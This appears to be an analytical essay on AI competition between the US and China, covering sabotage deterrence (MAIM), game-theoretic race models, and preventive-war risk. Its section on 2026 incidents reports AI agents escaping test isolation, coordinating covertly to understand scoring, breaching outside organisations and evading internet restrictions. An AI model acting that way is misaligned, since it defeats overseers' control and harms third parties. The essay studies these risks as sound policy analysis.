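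The timing of that offer is a problem because China would be giving up its last chance to act in exchange for a promise the United States could soon break without consequence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can make war attractive to a declining state even when both sides would prefer a bargain. An American offer would be more believable if it came before victory was certain, or if it included limits that China could check for itself.

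### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep either country from trying to dominate the other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt chaired the national security commission that first made the race argument official, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

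On this reasoning, a country that built a superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who overpowered the Aztecs. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop any project to build one. A government that expected them to do so would have little to gain from starting.

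A rival would have several ways to interfere, and it could move from the least violent to the most:

1. Its spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Its hackers or recruited insiders damage the work secretly, for example by corrupting training data.
3. It attacks a data centre's power or cooling openly through computer networks.
4. It strikes the data centre with missiles or other weapons.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

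Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, because large projects are fairly easy to sabotage. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, they argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from competing for military advantage. To keep MAIM stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI. A government needs to see enough of its rival's work to judge whether to act.

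Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find this kind of deterrence promising. In a race, each side tries to speed up and slow its rival down, whereas under MAIM both sides slow down because a project that got too far ahead would provoke an attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions, and the threat fails if any step in the argument fails. The main disputes are about whether governments could agree on a line, detect a rival crossing it, and respond effectively without starting a war.

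#### Where is the line?

Nuclear deterrence benefited from some obvious red lines, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, but AI research has none as clear. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters thought they would be hard to apply. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger, one interviewee said. For instance, a limit on the size of a training run is easy to state, but a developer could stay under it and still reach dangerous capabilities with a better algorithm.

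Hendrycks and colleagues most fear AI that improves itself without people, which tends to develop gradually. If progress toward it were measured by the share of research that AI leads, as in Anthropic's estimates for Claude, it would be hard to name the percentage at which China should attack. Some vagueness might help, because a cautious government would stop well short of any point that might provoke an attack, but a bold one would keep going until its rival surprised it with an attack.

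#### Could a rival see what was happening?

Spy satellites can find a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of how much computing it does. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks governments can make informed estimates of each other's total computing power. But in his essay for RAND he doubts they can tell from outside whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. A country may also run data centres abroad.

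Even inside information might not settle the matter. In the RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, officials had to decide whether technical claims about AGI were true before choosing a response. A government could attack a project that was no threat, or wait for proof until it was too late.

The first step of MAIM, espionage, is meant to solve this. It is realistic today because AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced government hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this may not last. If companies made their projects very secure against hacking and sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. This puts two American goals in conflict, because better security protects the lead from theft but also removes the milder ways a frightened rival could slow American progress.

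#### Would sabotage work?

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are more doubtful in their April 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. An operator can repair a damaged cooling system, restart a training run from a saved copy and move work to another site.

In *Red Kraken*, a simulation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, China used AI agents in cyberattacks that disrupted American ports and supply networks during a crisis. The aim was to gain time and create confusion, with little lasting damage. A three-day delay could matter a great deal to an army trying to ship forces overseas, but it would hardly matter to an AI developer with a lead of several months. The infrastructure that data centres need is within reach, however. CSIS notes that Volt Typhoon,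 a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had lasting access to energy, water and communications systems.

The earlier formula for the lag gives a rough idea of how much damage China would have to do. With five times China's computing power, the United States leads by about seven months. If an attack permanently destroyed half of American AI computing power, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and the lead to

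ln 2.5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.34 years, or about four months.

China would have to destroy four-fifths of America's AI chips to eliminate the lead this way. An attack could do more harm if the most advanced project occupied only one or two sites, or if the attackers also destroyed the model and its backups. But this estimate suggests an attack on a few data centres would delay the United States without letting China catch up.

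Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that a saboteur can succeed without winning the race if it convinces its rival that an attempt at dominance would never be completed, and that it can attack again or use more violent means if the first attack fails. But secret sabotage is a poor way to convince a rival of this, because an engineer who mistakes it for a fault will repair the damage and carry on.

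#### Could it stay limited?

The last objection is that sabotage between nuclear powers could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues present physical attacks as a last resort, and building data centres in remote places would reduce the deaths from such attacks. Secrecy might also help, since a government that suffers a covert attack can choose not to respond. But the proposal depends on a believable threat of violence, because otherwise a government could endure the milder steps. During a crisis, each side would also have to judge whether an attack on a power station was about AI or was the start of a wider war.

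In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Each country would give the other assurances about its intentions as superintelligence approached. This does not require a believable threat of attack, but it brings back the problem of whether a rival would keep its word.

### Would China attack first?

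A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. States that feared a decisive shift in power have started wars for this reason before. A nuclear-armed rival raises the price enormously, as a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of striking. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

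*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose a state loses 1 unit by striking and another 100 if the strike fails and its target retaliates. If the strike is 90% likely to succeed, the prize has to be worth about 12 units to justify it. At 50% the prize has to be worth 102, and at 10% it has to be worth 910. A target that can reliably retaliate pushes the chance of success towards zero, so no realistic prize is large enough.

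This calculation assumes that a state that waits is safe. The same paper models an AI race in which it is not, because the winner dominates completely and the loser has no way to retaliate. Fear of that outcome makes attacking look much better. If a state expected waiting to cost it 50 units, the prize needed at a 50% chance of success would fall from 102 to

(1 + 50 − 50) / 0.5 = 2.

The danger therefore comes mostly from what a government thinks will happen if it does nothing. The model's assumption that the loser cannot retaliate is its weakest part. A country that came second in AI would still have its nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to disarm it. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, waiting would be much safer than the model assumes.

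Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. Training a model breaks no treaty and kills no one, so a government would struggle to justify a war over it to its own generals, let alone its allies.

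These reasons would weaken if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Rendall and colleagues compare such a moment to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. But China would probably have less certain evidence about an AI project than the United States had from its aerial photographs of the missiles, and no demand to make as simple as removing them.

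#### Crises at machine speed

Brundage is more worried. He argues that a state might feel compelled to strike, even with incomplete information, if it believed that a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent or provide an unstoppable cyber weapon. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build military contacts. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving no time to do the same.

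He also describes a "flash war" that neither side intends, driven by automated systems much as trading programs drove the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One side's systems respond to what looks like an attack, the other side's systems respond to that, and serious harm follows before any leader understands what is happening. Existing hotlines may be too slow to help in such a war.

The two kinds of crisis call for different remedies, because keeping people in charge of the decision to fire would make a flash war less likely but would not stop a leader who calmly decided that waiting was too dangerous. In 2025, Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which was at the fast end of expert opinion. If progress is slower, governments will have more time to prepare for both kinds of crisis.

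#### Taiwan's chip factories

A contest over AI between the United States and China could most easily become a war in Taiwan, because the two countries already have a dispute there. China claims the island, and TSMC's factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait would end in fighting.

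If China were losing, it might see Taiwan's chip factories as the one place where it could hurt American AI without attacking America. Export controls already deny China the best of these chips, so it would lose less than the United States if production stopped. But destroying or blockading the factories would not affect the chips already running in American data centres, so America's advantage in computing power would shrink only as China's own factories added more chips than America could get elsewhere. A Chinese leader who feared an intelligence explosion within months would gain little from an attack that took years to have its full effect.

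Capturing the factories would probably not give China a working supply of chips either. The factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on foreign materials and engineers, and production could stop if these were cut off. China would also risk war with the United States and severe damage to its own economy. On balance, the chips make Taiwan more valuable to both sides and a crisis there harder to settle, but they don't give China a good reason to start one.

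### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues that a long, cautious approach to AGI could be riskier than a fast one if the danger lies in uncertainty. She expects the most dangerous time to be the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the early nuclear era, between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

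Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, and to warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on what was likely to happen. She imagines governments and companies building their own systems, rather than relying on a single one run by the United Nations, and sharing some rules for testing them and presenting the results.

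Whether speed reduces the total risk depends on how it affects the annual risk. Suppose the chance of war during the ambiguous period is 2% a year.

| Length of the period | Yearly chance of war | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% | 33% |
| 5 years | 2% | 10% |
| 5 years | 8% | 34% |

Shortening the period from 20 years to five cuts the total risk by more than two-thirds if the yearly risk stays the same. But if rushing makes each year four times as dangerous, the benefit disappears. Brundage argues that rushing would do something like this, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead.

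Besides speed, Kreps's case depends on the assumption that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing use and other disclosures. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that opens up while its rival stays secret could lose out, and that authoritarian states may resist disclosure more than democracies do. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that has automated its research would have good reasons to keep its best model to itself. Progress would then be hardest to follow when it was fastest.

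The length of the ambiguous period is disputed. Kreps expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's forecast is closer to the truth, the period will be short whatever governments do, so they have little to gain by hurrying. The stronger part of Kreps's argument is about openness, which governments could pursue at any speed.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, propose that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The United States would mainly make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would not disrupt its progress, and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons.

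They are inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mueller explains the reasoning in an earlier essay for RAND. A state can avert an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, by threatening to retaliate, or by making peace more attractive. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, but protection works even when the attacker is unknown. The United States might, for example, spread its computing over more sites and keep secure copies of its models.

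This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which each country's projects have to stay vulnerable so that neither dares to go too far. Under Rideout, a Chinese attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk. The second part of the strategy would also give the United States less reason to rush, because if it could cope with a rival's AI weapons, coming second for a few months would not be a catastrophe.

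China might not find this reassuring. If it feared American dominance, it would see data centres it could no longer sabotage and defences against the weapons it was counting on, and it might decide to act before the work was finished. Rideout would be most stabilising if China could protect itself in the same way, but an American government that wanted the largest possible lead would be reluctant to allow that.

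## Does racing make a catastrophe more likely?

Racing makes a catastrophe more likely if developers gain speed by giving up precautions. In simple models of the contest, the temptation to do so can be strong, but a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, which gives some support to the argument for keeping America far ahead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work after serious incidents, but no government agreed to a slower pace.

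### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

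Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to it, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore cuts its safety and competes if

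*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can be as careful as it likes up to that point without losing. Being less careful would add to the danger and gain it nothing. Its safety level is therefore

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The leader wins in both cases, but it can take more care when its rival minds losing less.

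| Leader's safety when its lead is | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Both sides of the argument about racing can use this result. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it reaches 1, as supporters of a large American lead would expect. Halving the hostility, *e*, has the same effect. But an export control that raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raised *e* from 0.4 to 0.6 would leave safety unchanged at 0.5.

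In this model, a lead of 1 is the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all saved three years, America's lead of about seven months would be 7/36, or roughly 0.2. If it saved one year, the same lead would be almost 0.6. No one has measured this saving, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much safety the present lead allows.

#### Why knowing more can be worse

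Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which teams know different amounts about each other. They draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No one knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
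|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, with *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, with *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. This counts against Kreps's hope that governments would be safer if they could follow each other's progress. But the information in this model is only about how close the rivals are. The model includes no promises to slow down, so it does not cover the effect of learning that a rival has kept one.

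The table also shows that more competitors usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

The model treats every precaution as a delay, which exaggerates the conflict between safety and speed. Customers will not pay much for an AI agent that ignores their instructions, so some safety work also makes a better product. Competition most threatens precautions that bring the developer no revenue, such as a long test for a rare but catastrophic failure.

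### When would two countries hold back?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone races and ask how careful the racers will be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, examines whether two countries would choose to race at all. In the model, each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them builds AGI.

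The country that builds AGI first receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*, which stands for loss of control, misuse and war.

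When the rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings the cost *c* on itself. Accelerating pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When the rival accelerates, both countries face *c* anyway, so accelerating always pays.

Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, but numbers make the result easier to see. Let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25. The left side of the condition is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table shows what a country can expect when the danger is below 20 and when it is above 20.

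| This country | Its rival | Value if *c* = 10 | Value if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

With *c* = 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title. With *c* = 30, a country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. Both could then hold back and get 60 each or, if they distrust each other, accelerate and get 30 each.

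The same payoffs show how much trust they need. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it should hold back too when

*q* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

It has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival when *c* = 30, but only 20% sure when *c* = 100.

#### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is highly dangerous. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and races only because it expects the other to race. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

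Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race. On those assumptions, racing makes sense only if superintelligence would overwhelm every other military. But losing control of something that powerful would threaten the survival of the country that built it. The technology would also have to improve very quickly, since otherwise rivals would catch up, and rapid improvement leaves little time to learn how to control it. They also warn of war and of concentrated power at home.

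In both the RAND report (Abraham and colleagues) and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman), the conclusion about racing depends on how large the danger is compared with the advantage of coming first. The RAND report leaves this open, while *The Manhattan Trap* holds that whatever increases the advantage also increases the danger.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing about how bad a failure would be, but less so about how likely it is. A government could believe that superintelligence would be decisive and also trust its engineers to control it. They describe such a case themselves, in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If the leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it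 brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

Both models also hold only if the two governments see the danger in roughly the same way. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead puts an enormous value on coming first. A leader who believes that and thinks loss of control is science fiction will treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true danger is high.

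Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats one racing country as no less dangerous than two. If a second reckless programme added more than 20 to the harm in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Such an increase may be realistic for loss of control, because either programme could fail.

#### How quickly would cheating come to light?

Countries can change course as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Suppose that both countries promise to hold back, and that each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. A round is then in effect the time it takes to notice. If both speeds bring in the same returns along the way, the promise holds when

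*r* × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*,

where *r* is the chance that AGI arrives before the cheating comes to light.

In the earlier example with *c* = 10, both countries raced when they made a single decision, but they can now sustain restraint if *r* is below one-half. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore keep an agreement while AGI is some way off and cheating is easy to spot. The agreement would become fragile during an intelligence explosion, when a country might finish racing before its rival noticed it had started. Restraint is also harder to sustain if racing brings rewards along the way, as it does for companies that earn the most revenue from their newest models.

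#### The size of the gap

How far one country leads the other affects whether they can strike a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which a leader and a follower build up knowledge without knowing when the decisive breakthrough will come. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research.

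They find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader has no reason to give anything to a follower that is too far behind to pose a threat, while a follower that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to stop. But if ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a follower may agree not to compete because it is so far behind.

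The leader can sometimes get the follower to stop racing by sharing technology when offering money would fail. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the follower had fallen too far behind to resume the race, and the follower would foresee this and refuse. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

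Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty is one reason, and another is that many of the others rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

On this account, the largest possible American lead could make an agreement harder to reach, because Washington would have less need for one. The model does not measure the gap in months, so it cannot show whether a seven-month gap is too large or too small. The United States is also moving away from sharing, and published research and distillation already give Chinese companies some of what it could offer.

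### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Rushed development could end in disaster because developers do not fully understand what they are training. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI for what it does but leaves the reasons for its behaviour largely unknown. Many different goals could produce the same good conduct in training and very different conduct afterwards. Testing does not settle which goals an AI has, because frontier models can often tell that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they can. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

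Some people conclude from this danger that the most responsible country should get ahead and stay there. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion, while a country with a rival close behind could not. The same logic applies to a larger *D* in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

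Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the best argument for it. Safety researchers may need very capable models to study, because methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. They may also need them as assistants, since AI that can do research could work on alignment. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research as well.

Critics of racing mainly argue that it leaves less time at every stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Competition also draws people and chips away from safety work and towards making models more capable.

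Suppose America and China start with equal AI capability, and at the normal pace both would reach a dangerous level in 12 months. If America races, it gets there in six months and can then stop and work on safety until China catches up.

| What happens | Months before the dangerous level | Months America stops there | Total months | Total if the later months count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
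| America races and China keeps its pace | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| America races and China arrives after 10 months | 6 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| America races and does not stop | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both countries race equally fast | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Racing never adds to the total number of months for safety work, because the safe period ends when the rival arrives. It moves some of that work to a time when researchers have better models, and it may make the rival hurry. Aschenbrenner's plan can therefore work only if the later months are much more useful than the earlier ones, China does not keep pace, and America does stop.

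The example also shows that having a lead is different from racing to enlarge it. America could use its existing lead of about seven months to work on safety without speeding up first.

#### Would the leader stop?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as developers know how to handle more capable systems than they have built. Safety tests can show developers when they are about to build a system they don't know how to handle. This helps only if they can stop, and competition makes stopping harder. Racing therefore reduces the value of much of the safety research meant to make it safe.

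Some of the necessary work also has little to do with computer science. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe:

- misaligned AI takes power from humans;
- a person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else;
- one country attacks another to stop it from reaching AGI;
- a series of AI-driven disruptions brings down social systems;
- people gradually hand control to AI because competition rewards them for it.

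Solving alignment would remove only one of the five dangers, misaligned AI, though obedient systems might help with the others. If each danger had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Perfect alignment would lower it to about 11%. These percentages are invented, and the risks may not be independent. But the remaining dangers call for laws, treaties and public debate, which better models cannot speed up as easily as they can speed up research.

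Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American government would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. His plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence, that Washington could then pressure Beijing into accepting American safety rules without unacceptable harm, and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal. They see little sign of this last commitment in the Trump administration, and point out that staff cuts in early 2025 affected most federal employees who worked on AI. That judgement is somewhat too harsh, since CAISI still tests frontier models and the administration's plan proposes research into how they work. However, neither activity commits the government to halt development if the results are bad.

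#### Does restraint hand over the lead?

Supporters of racing reply that if China will race regardless, an American slowdown removes few of the dangers and makes a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race anyway.

Their own payoffs make this reply hard to dismiss. After allowing for the risks of racing and doubts about the prize, they give a country 3 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country that took its rival's choice as fixed would have no reason to hold back.

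They answer that China's choice can depend on America's. Let *a* be the chance that China races if America does, and *b* the chance that it races if America holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2*a* to America and restraint is worth 3 − 3*b*, so restraint is better if *b* is less than two-thirds of *a*. For example, if China were 90% likely to race when America did, restraint would be better only if it reduced that chance to below 60%.

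American restraint is therefore worth more the more China is racing out of fear rather than for its own reasons. Public evidence suggests that China has not begun an all-out race, which makes a low *b* plausible, but China's wish to lead in AI by 2030 keeps *b* well above zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would make the case for restraint stronger than they calculate.

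### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the test's scoring system.

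OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The incident also shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days without noticing.

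Other organisations had similar failures. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Agents in one of AISI's evaluations also took unauthorised action against real targets.

These incidents are strong evidence that loss of control is a practical problem, but weak evidence that racing causes it. AISI, a government institute that does not compete to build frontier models, also had an incident. To blame competition, an investigator would have to show that a company skipped a precaution to save time. Competition may still have contributed by producing more capable agents before anyone knew how to contain them.

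#### The companies' pauses

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

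A more serious interruption followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) and a Press Trust of India report. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

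The pauses show that companies will give up some speed for safety, even in fierce competition. But each pause came after something had gone wrong, so the pauses do not show that a lead makes companies careful in advance. The companies also had other reasons to stop, since an agent that attacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers.

The effect on the American lead was small. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of seven months, and the national lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it. Within days of OpenAI's September announcement, Google presented a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. The August pause was also too short to show whether China would slow down if America did.

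In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. It supports the claim that a lead allows a developer to be cautious, but it also means that close competition between American companies could use up the safety margin that America's lead over China is supposed to provide.

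#### Amodei's proposal and Trump's reply

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither company promised to slow down alone.

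Companies would behave this way in a trust dilemma, where each would accept a slower pace if the others did, but also if they wanted credit for caution without slowing down. The evaluators could help distinguish the two, because outsiders with access to a company can see whether it keeps a promise. Not every competitor agreed that a promise was necessary. Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, but Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

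Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, arguing that America was ahead and should stay there. But on 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Better controls might prevent another Hugging Face incident, but the companies can adopt them without slowing AI development.

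Trump's position is the strongest evidence from 2026 against Aschenbrenner's hope. The United States had a lead of several months and recent evidence of AI agents out of control, and the heads of two leading companies had asked for a slower pace, but Trump still chose speed. A defender of the plan could answer that it is too early to use the lead to slow down, because no one has built superintelligence. But a government that waits for the intelligence explosion would have to decide faster, under more pressure from rivals and with more at stake.

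### The US–China talks and the problem of verification

On 25 September, after the summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for warning of AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By late November, Bessent had described plans to exchange methods for testing models and reported an agreement to involve humans in military decisions that use AI.

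The results of these talks address the risk of accidents more than the speed of the race. A warning about a runaway AI agent could keep one country from mistaking the agent's actions for an attack by the other. Keeping humans in military decisions lowers the risk that an automated system starts a war, though Rendall and colleagues warn that automating launch decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear powers that are falling behind. Neither government has yet given up any of its position in the race, so the talks show only that the two can cooperate when they have to give up little.

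Rival countries could still reduce the danger by sharing what they learn about alignment. Each has a reason to do so, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries may be able to share methods for testing AI systems in the same way. Sharing test results would be riskier, because the results would reveal how close the two countries are in capability, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

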